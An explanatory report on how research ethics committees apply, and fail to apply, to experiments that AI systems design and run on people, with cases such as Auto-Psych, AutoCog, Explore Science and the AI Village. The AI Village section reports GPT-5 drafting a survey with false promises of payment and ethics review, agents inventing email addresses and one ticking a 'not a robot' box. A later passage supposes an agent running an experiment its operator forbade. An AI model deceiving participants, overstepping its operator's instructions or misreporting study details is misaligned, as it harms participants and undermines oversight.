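# Ethical limits on experiments that AI systems design and run on people, animals and ecosystems

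## What is research ethics review, and what counts as an AI-run experiment?

In research ethics review, a committee examines a planned study before it starts and can refuse it. Most countries have some version of this for research on people. Review assumes that a person, the investigator, conducts the study and answers for it to the committee. In a growing number of experiments, an AI system does part of the investigator's job. The system picks what to test, robots or online platforms carry out the test, and the system uses the result to pick the next test. Such an experiment is AI-run whether or not a human checks each choice.

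### Why committees review research

After the Second World War, a court at Nuremberg tried Nazi physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and the trials produced a code of standards for judging such experiments. The code did not end abuse elsewhere. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service tracked untreated syphilis in poor, rural black men at Tuskegee, Alabama. It withheld effective treatment long after such treatment became generally available, to avoid interrupting the study.

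Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974, which created a commission to work out the principles that research on people should follow. The commission's answer was the Belmont Report of 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the full text online, and HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* is still the usual starting point for American committees. It has three principles, each with a practical requirement attached:

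- Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. It leads to informed consent, which needs adequate information, real understanding and freedom from pressure.
- Beneficence means doing no harm, and making possible benefits as large and possible harms as small as one can. It leads to a systematic assessment of risks and benefits.
- Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. It leads to scrutiny of how investigators select subjects, and in particular whether they chose people merely because they were easy to reach or easy to manipulate.

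The commission also observed that research usually has a formal protocol, a written plan that states an objective and the procedures for reaching it. A committee approves this protocol.

### Three committees

In the United States, three kinds of committee review research. An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), reviews research on people. The main regulation is the Common Rule, and its current text is in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An ethics committee needs at least five members, including one from a scientific field, one from outside science and one with no tie to the institution. Before approving a study, the members must find that its design minimizes risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. They must also find that the selection of subjects is fair and that the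 investigator will seek consent.

An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) reviews how a study will use animals. The regulations in eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* require a chair and at least two other members, and the committee must include a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution. Public Health Service policy is stricter and requires at least five members, one of them a scientist experienced in animal research, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025).

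A proposal to an animal committee must give the species, the approximate number of animals, the reasons for using them, a complete description of what the investigator will do to them, the measures against pain and any method of euthanasia. The investigator must also have looked for alternatives to painful procedures, which is part of the three Rs (replacement, reduction and refinement). The regulation gives the committee no general power to prescribe how scientists conduct their research or how they design it, which is the part an AI system would take over.

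An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews laboratory work with engineered or hazardous biological material. The April 2024 NIH Guidelines require at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community. The committee assesses how strictly the laboratory must contain the material and whether its facilities and staff are adequate. If the work involves a gene drive, a genetic element that spreads through a population faster than ordinary inheritance, the committee should also assess the effect on ecosystems.

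NIH plans to change these biosafety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending review from engineered genetic material to biohazards in general, and describes the three committees as the pillars of institutional oversight. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. NIH (2026) planned to publish the final version in fall 2026. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines will apply until at least spring 2027.

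### From submission to suspension

All three committees follow roughly the same sequence. The investigator submits a protocol and the members consider it, often at a meeting. For an ethics committee, a majority of members, including a nonscientist, must attend, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. To give a sense of scale, one of NIH's own biosafety committees scheduled three hours for a meeting on the afternoon of April 1, 2026, and ten members joined by video, two of them unaffiliated (minutes, NIH, 2026).

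Some lower-risk research can be approved without full committee review. One experienced member of an ethics committee may approve certain listed kinds of study if they carry minimal risk, meaning no more than that of daily life or routine examinations. The same member may approve minor changes to a study already under way, but only the full committee can reject either. One qualified member of an animal committee can approve a proposal unless a colleague asks for full review. Biosafety committees currently have no such option, according to a comparison of old and new rules by NIH (2026), but the draft policy would create one. Even now, some low-risk experiments may begin on the day the investigator files the paperwork.

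After approval, the investigator must keep to the protocol. Changes to it, called amendments, normally need approval before they take effect. The Common Rule makes an exception only when the change removes an apparent immediate hazard to a subject. Animal committees must approve "significant" changes in the care and use of animals. Under the biosafety Guidelines, an investigator whose work needs prior approval may not modify it until the committee approves the change.

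The committees also review work after approving it. Studies that went before a full ethics committee are reviewed again at least once a year, with some exceptions. Animal committees inspect facilities every six months and review each activity from scratch at least every three years. Biosafety committees review work periodically, and the draft policy would limit each approval to three years.

An ethics committee can suspend a study that departs from the committee's requirements or has caused subjects unexpected serious harm. An animal committee can suspend an activity that departs from the approved description, but only by majority vote at a meeting with a quorum. Under the biosafety Guidelines, the committee must report significant problems to the institution and to NIH within 30 days, but the Guidelines do not list suspension among its functions.

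### The closed loop

A laboratory robot that works through a chemist's list of tests is ordinary automation. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, draws the line at the point where the machine also selects the experiments and interprets the results, so that one round determines the next. That cycle is a closed loop. An early example is Adam, a "robot scientist" that King and colleagues built in the 2000s to find out what particular genes do in yeast. It worked in this order:

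1. Adam started with background knowledge and several competing hypotheses, written in formal logic, each with a probability.
2. It selected an experiment whose result would help to tell the hypotheses apart.
3. Laboratory robots carried out the experiment.
4. Adam interpreted the data and revised the probabilities.
5. It went back to step 2 with the new probabilities.

Nobody can write down the later steps in advance. As a made-up example, suppose gene A and gene B are equally likely to control some trait, and a test should come out positive 90% of the time if A is responsible and 20% of the time if B is. A positive result raises the probability that A is responsible from 50% to 82% (0.45 divided by the sum of 0.45 and 0.10), while a negative result lowers it to 11%. The sensible next test may well differ between the two cases. Over ten rounds with two possible results each, the loop could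 follow any of 1,024 histories.

People also confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand, according to *AI for Science in Space* (2026).

### Who takes which decision

Researchers grade systems like Adam by how much of the work they leave to people. An appendix to *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about a language model, gives one five-level scale. The scale is for computing experiments in AI research, but it also applies to other fields because its levels are defined by who designs, launches, monitors and redirects the work. The table below shows who makes each of five decisions at each level. The scale doesn't cover stopping an experiment, so the last column is inferred from what each level leaves to people.

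| Level | The question | The design | The launch | The next step | The stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Person | Person, as a template | AI, from the template | Preset sweeps and retries | Person, with automatic alerts |
| 3 | Person | AI, if routine | AI | AI | Person, for major failures |
| 4 | Person | AI | AI | AI | Unclear; people set resource limits |
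| 5 | AI | AI | AI | AI | Unclear; people set operating constraints |

AI-run experiments begin at level 3. At level 2 the software only carries out choices that a person has already made.

A single number can mislead, however. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) prefers a profile made up of four questions: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles physical execution and recovery, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. (Nothing in the profile covers who can stop the work, which an ethics committee would surely want to know.)

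The A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows why the profile is useful. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) cites it as a demonstration of full autonomy, with a loop that runs independently of human supervision. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes people involved throughout. Robots grind and bake powders overnight, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round, but scientists set the direction of inquiry. If a rack jams at night, work stops and an alert goes to a graduate student, who can log in remotely and try to fix it. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials in the laboratory's 2023 paper were new, and the paper later received a correction. A committee that relied on the label "fully autonomous" would misunderstand who was in charge.

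*Benchmarking Autonomy* calls full autonomy an unacceptable operational risk at large national facilities shared by many research teams, because failures there are expensive and the experiments vary so much. That judgement is about equipment and lost time. The case for holding back is presumably stronger when the experiment is run on a person or an animal.

The most useful test for a committee may be the one in *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which is whether a person must approve a physical experiment before the system can run it in ordinary operation. The sophistication of the software does not settle this, because a team of AI agents may need approval at every consequential step, while a simple controller may complete a narrow experiment without any.

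A researcher can also approve a series of experiments once, at the start, instead of approving each one. In the chemistry system of *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a researcher approves the limits of a series and starts it. The AI agent chooses measurements within those limits but cannot change them. It also has no direct access to the instrument, because separate laboratory software validates and logs every request. In a physical trial, the agent compared oxidants, flagged samples that had failed to transfer, and identified the best oxidant and dose. An independent analysis of the data gave the same ranking. Limits like these define a design space, the set of experiments the system may choose from.

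Experiments with powders, oxidants and yeast show how AI-run experiments work, but ethics and animal committees do not exist to protect these things. This report covers AI-run experiments that may harm people, animals or ecosystems. It excludes experiments in which an AI system is itself the subject, such as a test of whether a model will deceive its users, because they raise different questions.

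### What review takes for granted

The most basic assumption behind the procedures of ethics and animal committees is that each study has a human investigator, which hardly needed stating when people ran every study. The committees address their decisions to that person and, if they refuse a study, hear the person's reply. If software chose the experimental procedure, the person replying may never have seen it.

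Reviewers also assume that the plan is fixed. An animal ethics committee expects a complete description of what the investigator will do to the animals, but in a closed-loop experiment much of that has not been decided when the proposal is submitted.

Pace is another problem. According to Sisson, the A-Lab completes its rounds about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. At that rate, a committee that reviewed the work once a year would find about a century's worth of human-paced research. Experiments on living subjects will mostly be slower, since a mouse or a patient takes time to respond, but an online study of behaviour need not be much slower. The problems of plan and pace make each other worse. A system that waited for approval before every new step could comply with the amendment rules, but it would lose much of the speed that made it worth building.

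The rules were written for studies run within one institution, or by a few that know about each other. The Common Rule requires a single ethics committee to review most American studies that span several institutions, while each institution stays responsible for its own subjects. An AI-run study might combine one company's model, another company's recruitment platform and a contract laboratory, and some of these may have no ethics committee.

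Finally, review depends on someone being able to identify the subjects. The Common Rule generally requires consent from "each prospective subject", which an investigator can seek when enrolling people one at a time. An AI system that posts messages on a public forum, or chooses where to release an organism outdoors, can affect people and animals that nobody enrolled.

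## What have AI systems already done with human participants?

In four projects from 2025 and 2026, AI systems planned online psychology experiments and collected data from human participants. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why psychology is well suited to this. Researchers in some branches of the field write their theories as computer programs, which language models can also write. Software can also place orders directly with platforms that recruit paid participants, so an AI system can hire 40 people without anyone's help.

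The tasks were mild, and one project's consent screen warned only of possible fatigue or boredom. An ethics committee would be more interested in who made each decision and who could have caught a mistake.

### Explore Science: one experiment, three papers

Explore Science is a company in Brisbane, Australia. Its system has more than 50 AI agents, which run on commercial language models, and a master agent hands out the work. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the empirical loop*, report that the system took three studies from hypothesis to finished manuscript. (Four of the seven authors work for the company.)

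People gave the agents three tools that other researchers had already validated: a test of visual memory, a test of rotating shapes in the mind, and a questionnaire about how vividly a person can picture things. The choice was small partly because the agents could only use tools that the ethics approval covered. People also supplied the finished web page, including the participant information and consent form.

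Within those limits, the agents chose the hypotheses, calculated how many people the study needed, and wrote a preregistration (a plan recorded before data collection, so that any later change to the question is visible). They set the age and eyesight requirements and wrote the code that created a draft of the study on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid participants. They then analysed the data and wrote the papers.

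Each study took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, on top of roughly $4,500 in participant payments. Half the processing time went on data analysis. Setting up recruitment cost 8 cents and took the agents an average of 30 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake unless somebody has arranged a pause.

Bellberry, an Australian ethics committee, approved Wehr and colleagues' studies, and then a person checked the draft and launched it by hand. The software could have published the study itself with a single command, but the researchers say they added the manual step to ensure human oversight and ethical compliance. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout data collection. The recruitment platforms removed identifying details before the agents received any data.

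In all, 288 people signed up. One produced no data and ten did not finish, which left 277.

Only the first of the three studies collected any data. For studies 2 and 3, the agents came up with new hypotheses and tested them on the same 277 people's answers. This took no more of the participants' time, but it left study 3 with fewer than half of the 566 people the agents had calculated it needed. The system includes an agent that can order a follow-up experiment after reading the results of the last one, but no result from these participants led to a new experiment on people.

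Most of the faults were in the write-ups. Expert reviewers praised the statistics and the coverage of earlier research, but found that the study 2 paper gave different participant numbers in different sections. In the study 3 paper, the agents confused a preregistered threshold of 70% with the 65% they had actually applied. The study 1 paper did not discuss a significant relationship in its own results, and the papers on studies 2 and 3 made claims the data did not support. Wehr and colleagues point out that such faults are familiar in human papers too. They still matter for oversight, because a committee that reviews a study after approving it depends largely on what the investigator reports, and an agent that gives inconsistent participant numbers in a paper could do the same in a report to the committee.

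The system limits how long code can run, vets software packages before installing them, and logs everything. These safety features mainly protect the computers. The participants' protection came from the fixed tasks, the committee and the people watching.

### Auto-Psych: software that launches its own experiments

Prystawski and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton built Auto-Psych, a system that runs experiments in a closed loop, with no manual launch. It starts with several published theories written as programs. Software picks the questions that best distinguish the theories, puts them into an experiment and recruits participants through Prolific. After the participants answer, one AI agent looks for patterns that the best current theory fails to explain, and others write new theories that might do better. The system then uses the theories it keeps to choose the next set of questions.

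A formula, rather than a language model, chooses the questions. It calculates their expected information gain:

EIG(S) = H(M) − E[H(M | k)]

Here S is a set of questions, M stands for the competing theories, k is a possible pattern of participants' answers, and H measures uncertainty about which theory is right. The gain is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty expected to remain after the answers come in. In the earlier made-up example of genes A and B, one test reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.6 bits on average, so the gain is about 0.4 bits. The gain is zero for a test whose results are equally likely under both hypotheses.

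The formula has no term for a participant's time or comfort. This hardly matters with coin flips, because none of the software's options are unpleasant. It would matter a great deal if the options included distressing photographs, because those that best separated two theories might also be the most upsetting.

The researchers applied Auto-Psych to three topics, and it recruited people for two of them. In one, participants saw two sequences of coin flips and picked the one that looked more random. In the other, called reference games, they saw a few pictures and a single word, and guessed which picture the speaker meant. Auto-Psych ran nine short experiments on each of these two topics, in three runs of three experiments each. For the third topic, it used 272,700 answers that other researchers had already collected.

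In the coin-flip experiments, 359 people completed 361 sessions. Each session took about five and a half minutes and paid $1.40. The reference games took two and a half minutes and paid $0.50. The main published figure for the reference games is 1,659 participants, which excludes 140 people who failed an attention check. An ethics committee would presumably count all 1,799, since those 140 gave their time too. The researchers then ran a preregistered follow-up with 1,225 participants.

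People made most of the decisions that a participant would notice, including the topics, the number of participants per experiment, the pay and the eligibility rules. AI agents could write the code for an experiment, but only within strict templates. The software inserted the researchers' consent form automatically, so agents could not omit it or improve its wording. The on-screen instructions explained the task but did not mention that software had picked the questions.

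All the experiments ran under a single Stanford protocol, number 20009. Each experiment after the first in a run depended on earlier results, so the committee cannot have seen the later ones when it approved the protocol. In effect, it approved a kind of experiment, and doing that is sound only if the limits on those experiments are tight enough.

Several things went wrong, though none seems to have hurt anyone. An error in the coin-flip template meant that participants saw the questions in order of expected information gain instead of in random order, so any effect of practice or fatigue is mixed up with the effect of question type. A template protects people by making every experiment alike, but this also means that a mistake in the template is repeated in every experiment. A separate bug threw out six of the eight theories that one run should have carried into its second experiment. Although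 the loop could launch experiments without people, the researchers intervened after the first experiment of one run, loosening the rule for discarding theories because the original rule would have left only one.

Two people each took part in two experiments. Another person completed the study but returned it on Prolific, and the researchers kept the answers. People on Prolific also withdraw from studies by returning them, so a committee might have asked whether this person meant to withdraw. A loop that collects every finished session would include the answers without this check.

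Prystawski and colleagues report that Auto-Psych found theories that predicted people's answers better than those it started with. The follow-up experiment confirmed this for two of the three reference-game runs. The winning theories on the two live topics had at least 17 adjustable parameters, while the theories they beat had at most seven. The researchers concede that psychologists may not find such models satisfying as explanations.

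### AutoCog: ten experiments inside a fixed design space

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system that works by setting two theories against each other. Participants in its experiments decide which of two fictitious products is better, using ratings from several experts. They know how accurate each expert is. AutoCog studies how people combine the ratings, in cycles that go like this:

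1. Two AI agents each take one theory. Each proposes an experiment that should favour its own theory, along with a statistic to measure the difference.
2. Software simulates participants under both theories. It accepts a proposal if the statistic would reliably separate the two theories with 25 participants.
3. AutoCog recruits 25 people for each experiment through Prolific and collects their choices.
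4. Another agent compares both theories with all the data so far and decides which one to revise or replace.
5. A further agent writes the new version, and the next cycle begins.

One run had five cycles of two experiments each, for a total of ten experiments and 250 participants. The experts' ratings in that run were either 0 or 1. A second run of the same size used numerical ratings. The researchers then tested the second run's main finding in a preregistered follow-up with 150 people.

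People set limits on the experimental designs in advance. Every question was a choice between two products, nobody answered more than 100 questions, the order was random, and participants got no feedback after each answer. The agents could vary the number of experts, the accuracy of each expert, the top of the rating scale and the pairs of products. Software rejected any proposal outside these limits. It is hard to see how an agent could have harmed anyone with the remaining choices.

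The studies ran under a Princeton protocol with a broad title, "Towards a unified understanding and reliable estimation of cognitive processes". Participants were aged 18 to 55, and sessions were limited to 20 minutes. Participants read on a consent screen that the study was minimal risk and that they could withdraw at any time. Jagadish and colleagues state that every stage, including data collection, ran without researcher intervention. Human control therefore came almost entirely from decisions made before the experiments began.

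Broad approval of this kind also exists outside the two American universities. *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes experiments that adapt to participants in real time. The participants joined under approved Max Planck Society protocols (number 2021-42). The paper suggests that such systems may eventually help design and select whole experiments, and it cites Auto-Psych and AutoCog as part of that development.

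People set the participants' pay. AutoCog paid $0.80 for a session of six to eight minutes, which works out to $6 to $8 an hour. Auto-Psych's payments work out to about $15 an hour for coin flips and $12 for reference games. An automated loop keeps the rate it starts with, so a low rate applies to everyone the system recruits.

AutoCog also has a questionable rule about weak experiments. Each agent may try up to three designs, with up to four statistics for each. If no combination passes the simulation check, AutoCog runs the last one anyway. Twenty-five people would then spend a total of about three hours on an experiment that AutoCog's own test had found unlikely to settle anything. This is a small waste for a survey about imaginary products. But when an experiment fails this check, an ethics committee has little expected knowledge to weigh against the risks. In a study that involved pain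 or a drug, the software should stop and refer the decision to a person.

However, AI-designed experiments might waste fewer participants. Jagadish and colleagues tested this with simulated people who followed one of two odd strategies, either repeating their last answer or trusting the least accurate expert first. When AI agents designed the experiments, AutoCog identified the strategy in five of six runs, though in one of those runs only as part of a mixture. With randomly generated experiments, it failed in all six. But Prystawski and colleagues point to other simulations in which random experiments gave better estimates than experiments chosen to distinguish between theories. Nobody has yet settled whether AI design makes better use of participants' time.

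The researchers also suggest running early searches on simulated participants and using real ones only to test the theories that pass. They acknowledge that how far this can go depends on how faithfully the simulation reproduces human behaviour.

The second run's main finding was that a rating advantage sways people more at the bottom of the scale than at the top, so an increase from 0 to 1 matters more than one from 4 to 5. In the follow-up, people chose the product with the low-end advantage 58% of the time, whereas a linear theory would predict 50%. Another preregistered test of the same idea only just passed. The finding is a real but modest addition to knowledge, and the experiments posed very little risk.

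### The AI Village: an experiment with no committee

AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public demonstration in which AI agents have their own computers, internet access and a group chat. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes what happened when the organisers told six agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents ran on GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so their clumsiness is a poor guide to what agents could do now.

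The organisers set the goal, and the agents chose to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI. Claude Opus 4.1's design included 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added rooms, time slots and human experimenters that did not exist. The agents had no money, premises or ethics approval.

The organisers also worried that the agents' draft design would mislead participants by promising payment, confidentiality and ethics approval that the agents did not have. They sent three messages to prevent this, suggested a design without those elements, and reminded the agents that they could recruit through email and Twitter. The agents then switched to an online survey.

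GPT-5 wrote a separate survey, which falsely promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board. The survey never reached a participant, but only because GPT-5 happened not to share the link with anyone, including the other agents. If it had posted the link, the false promises would have gone out unless a staff member had noticed them first.

The agents did reach people with a survey, which Claude Opus 4.1 created and Claude Sonnet 3.7 advertised by email and on Twitter. It attracted 39 participants over two weeks. The survey had no experimental condition, so there was nothing to compare and the data could not answer the agents' question. One item asked people whether they had feelings about the last digit of their birth year. Each participant presumably lost only a few minutes, but that time produced no benefit, which an ethics committee would probably have foreseen from a one-page description.

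Recruitment was careless too. The models made up most of the email addresses. They addressed one message to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Tekofsky did not know whether it had arrived. LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter all banned Gemini 2.5 Pro. While trying to open an account on the forum Hacker News, o3 ticked a box declaring that it was not a robot, then failed the audio test that followed. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a timeline whose AI-written summary warns of possible inaccuracies, also attributes much of the shortfall to such tests and to platform errors. Defences against spam therefore limited this experiment more than any research rule did. They would not have limited Auto-Psych or AutoCog, which recruited through Prolific's official channel for software.

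No ethics committee reviewed the project, so the organisers had to watch for problems themselves, and they had no fixed procedure for doing so. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, staff sometimes message agents that have strayed far from their goal, but they often hold back to see what will happen. That is reasonable when the agents are running a T-shirt shop with no customers, but harder to defend when strangers are answering their questions. Having a committee does not prevent every problem either. According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, the researcher in a University of Zurich experiment on AI persuasion on Reddit changed the method without seeking approval.

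### The four cases compared

Auto-Psych and AutoCog fit level 3 of the five-level scale of autonomy fairly well. People set the question, and the software handled routine design, launched the experiments and chose the next step. Explore Science does not fit any level because its agents chose the question, which is a level 5 task, but a person launched the study, as at level 1. The AI Village comes closest to level 5 and was the only one of the four projects without a committee.

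| Project | People who took part | Autonomy level | Ethics approval | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore Science | 288 | Mixed: AI chose the question, a person launched | Bellberry committee | A person checked the settings before launch; two people monitored messages |
| Auto-Psych | 359 and 1,799 | 3 | One Stanford protocol for all experiments | Templates and consent form fixed in advance; software launched each experiment |
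| AutoCog | 250 in each of two runs | 3 | Princeton protocol | Design space fixed in advance; no researcher intervention during a run |
| AI Village | 39 | About 5 | None | Staff watched and sent three messages |

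## Which AI-run experiments on people must be reviewed, and which escape review?

The AI Village gave strangers a survey without seeking ethics committee review, and US federal law probably did not require it to. The Common Rule applies only if the people doing or funding the work fall under it, the work counts as research on human subjects, and no exemption covers it. The 2018 version, which Congressional Research Service (2026) described in April, is still in force. Its definitions do not mention AI, so applying them to an experiment that software designs and runs takes some interpretation.

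### Who must follow the rule

The rule covers research that certain federal departments and agencies conduct or pay for. Fifteen had adopted it when *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* (Meyer, 2018) examined how it would apply to business. Universities usually go further than the law requires. Between 74% and 90% of institutions with a federal agreement had volunteered to apply the rule to all their research on people, and virtually every academic institution required review under its own policy. A university team running a closed-loop experiment on people without a federal grant would therefore still need a committee to review it.

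The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for experiments with the products it regulates, such as new drugs and medical devices. The rules also cover privately funded work, so a company that let an AI system choose doses of an experimental drug would still need a review.

That leaves out companies that take no federal money and test nothing the FDA regulates, as well as private individuals. Leaving out individuals hardly mattered when a decent experiment took training and months of work. But each AutoCog experiment cost only $20 in participant payments, and the agents designed the experiments.

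Some state laws fill the gap. Maryland, for instance, requires anyone doing research on people to follow the federal rules, whoever funds it. Probably few hobbyists know this. A recruitment platform that required proof of approval would probably catch more of them, but it would miss an agent that recruits on a public forum.

### What counts as research

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An AI-run experiment can easily meet this definition, because it describes an activity without specifying who carries it out. Doing the experiment badly does not exempt it, because the definition depends on the aim of the work. The AI Village's survey, for example, could not answer the agents' question, but the organisers had asked for an experiment.

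Most company testing falls outside the definition because of its aim. A firm that studies its customers only to improve its own product is doing quality improvement, even if it uses the same procedure as a scientist. In a study published in 2014, Facebook varied the emotional content of users' feeds to see whether moods spread from person to person. Meyer argues that the study served both to inform Facebook about its product and to contribute to social psychology. If Facebook had written up the results differently or kept them private, the same manipulation could easily have passed as pure quality improvement.

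The aim of an experiment is harder to identify when an agent designs it. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to increase sales, and the agent decides to test whether customers buy more when a message makes them feel guilty. Only the agent's working notes contain a hypothesis about human behaviour, so a committee that looked only at the owner's instruction would find no research. It would do better to read the agent's notes as well, and to treat a research aim in either place as enough to require review.

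### Subjects without a human experimenter

A living person becomes a human subject when an investigator gets information through "intervention or interaction" with them, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information about them. Removing names therefore helps a system avoid review if it only analyses old records, but not if it recruits people. The Explore Science agents never saw identifying details, but the 288 people who signed up were still subjects because they were recruited to do the tasks.

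"Intervention" is easy to apply to software, because it includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, which software can do by changing a web page. "Interaction" is harder to apply, because the rule describes it as communication or interpersonal contact "between investigator and subject". If a chatbot conducts an interview and is not an investigator, a very literal reader could conclude that no interaction took place.

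The chatbot probably cannot be the investigator. The Common Rule does not define "investigator", but its phrase "whether professional or student" suggests a person. The FDA's definition begins with "an individual who actually conducts" the investigation.

The sensible answer is to treat an AI system as its operator's instrument. A researcher who posts a questionnaire online obtains information through interaction even if absent when people respond, and committees have long reviewed online surveys. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) records a workshop at the federal Office for Human Research Protections, where Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech described a similar case. A robot teaches one group of people, researchers compare how much they eat with a group that had no lesson, and the study still counts as research. This was Jenkins's view, not official guidance, but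 some universities already work this way. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)* covers studies in which AI interacts with participants, serves as the intervention or manipulates their environment. The literal reading would also have the absurd result that a laboratory could escape review by automating all its contact with participants.

Treating the agent as an instrument, like a questionnaire, works well when an operator asks for an experiment and the agent runs one, as in Auto-Psych and AutoCog. It works less well for the shop owner, who never asked for an experiment. An agent that runs a study its operator has forbidden is more like a research assistant who has ignored the protocol. People enrolled by such an assistant are still research subjects, and people enrolled by the agent should count as subjects too.

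### Exempt experiments

Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule. The most relevant exemption for online AI-run experiments covers benign behavioural interventions and was introduced in the 2018 revision. The subjects must be adults who agree beforehand, and they respond in speech, writing or on a recording. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. The researchers must also record the answers without identities, unless disclosure would be harmless or a committee carries out a limited review. The rule's examples include online games and puzzles, so the coin-flip questions in Auto-Psych and the product choices in AutoCog would easily fit this category.

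The exemption also requires that the investigator "has no reason to think" subjects will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing. This makes sense when the investigator wrote the questions. But if an agent writes them during the study, an investigator who hasn't read them has no reason to think they will offend or embarrass anyone, so not reading them makes the exemption easier to claim. A committee could close this loophole by judging everything the study's limits allow the agent to do, including the worst question it could ask.

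Deception is another weak point in the exemption. A study that misleads people qualifies only if they agree in advance that they may be misled. In the AI Village, GPT-5 wrote a survey, never used, that falsely promised payment, though nobody had asked it to make that promise. If an agent did this partway through an exempt study, the study would no longer be exempt, and perhaps nobody would notice.

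It is also unclear what counts as agreeing beforehand. When the revision was new, Meyer pointed out that regulators had not said whether accepting broad terms of service would be enough, or whether people must agree to the particular study. If accepting the terms were enough, a system could run thousands of exempt experiments on users because they each ticked a box years ago. Requiring agreement to the particular study is much easier to defend, since nearly everyone accepts such terms without reading them.

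The rule does not specify who decides that a study is exempt. Federal guidance recommends that investigators not decide this for their own studies. For the same reason, an AI system should not decide whether its own experiments are exempt.

Some exemptions depend on the subject matter. Taste tests are exempt from review if the food meets certain safety conditions. This exemption could cover tests an AI system runs to identify the snack that people find hardest to stop eating.

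The table shows how the US rules apply to some made-up cases, assuming that the university reviews all its research on people and that the last two cases involve no federal money.

| Experiment | Review required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| University system gives volunteers mildly painful stimuli | Yes | Pain rules out the benign exemption |
| University system gives consenting adults short online puzzles | Usually exempt | Benign behavioural intervention |
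| University system analyses old records without names | Usually not | No contact and no identifiable information |
| Company system chooses doses of an experimental drug | Yes | FDA rules |
| Company system tests app messages on customers | No | Outside the Common Rule and FDA rules |
| Hobbyist's agent surveys strangers | No federal requirement | State law may differ |

### Software that experiments continuously

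The app-message case is by far the most common. By 2016, Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year, according to figures Meyer collected. A user of the search engine Bing was in about 15 experiments on any given day. Many of these were A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different users and compare the results.

An A/B test at least has a beginning and an end. Other systems adjust as they go, using methods that computer scientists call multi-armed bandits, after the slot machine. Such a system must balance exploring, which means trying options it has little data on, against exploiting, which means using the option that has done best so far. One standard method gives each option a score and always picks the highest:

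score = average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of people served so far, n is the number who received this option, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is large for options that few people have received.

Suppose an app has sent reminder A to 100 people, of whom 30% responded, and reminder B to 20 people, of whom 25% responded. A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.94, so the next person gets B, although A has the better response rate. If B's response rate stays at 25%, about 55 more people will get B before the software returns to A. If the two rates are accurate, the app will get about three fewer responses than if it had sent those people A, a loss called regret. B's score rises with t, the number of people so far, while the software is sending A, so the software never drops B for good and the experiment has no built-in end.

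Three lost responses are trivial for a reminder, but the same arithmetic applies when the options are drugs and the result is recovery. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, researchers first had "ethical" medical trials in mind, which would produce useful data while minimizing harm to patients. A trial that splits patients equally keeps giving half of them the worse drug until it ends, whereas a bandit gives that drug to fewer patients as the evidence builds up.

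In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) were early in treating autonomous experimentation as a problem of research ethics. They were concerned about its use in services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. They asked how people should design such systems, how the systems affect users, and why some common safeguards do not work well on them. In presenting the paper, they applied the three Belmont principles to users: protect their autonomy, minimize their risk and distribute the risk fairly.

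Consent is one such safeguard. A consent form can describe two versions of a page, but not the options that the system will pick next month in response to other people's behaviour. Asking for consent every time is hardly practical either. Meyer notes that a consent window on each visit would quickly destroy a platform like Facebook, and that explaining a behavioural study in advance would often ruin its results.

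To find out whether a back road is faster, a navigation app must send some drivers down it, and later drivers get the benefit. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, examined whether some groups might bear too much of this burden. They constructed an example, inspired by driving directions, with a majority and a minority of users. The minority's total regret, meaning its loss compared with always getting the best choice, stayed below a fixed limit when a standard algorithm served only the minority. When the algorithm served everyone, that regret grew with the square root of the number of users, so four times as many users meant about twice the loss.

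More data made things worse for the minority in this example, but in a slightly altered one the majority's presence helped the minority. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes. So it isn't enough for a committee to ask a company to use a fair algorithm.

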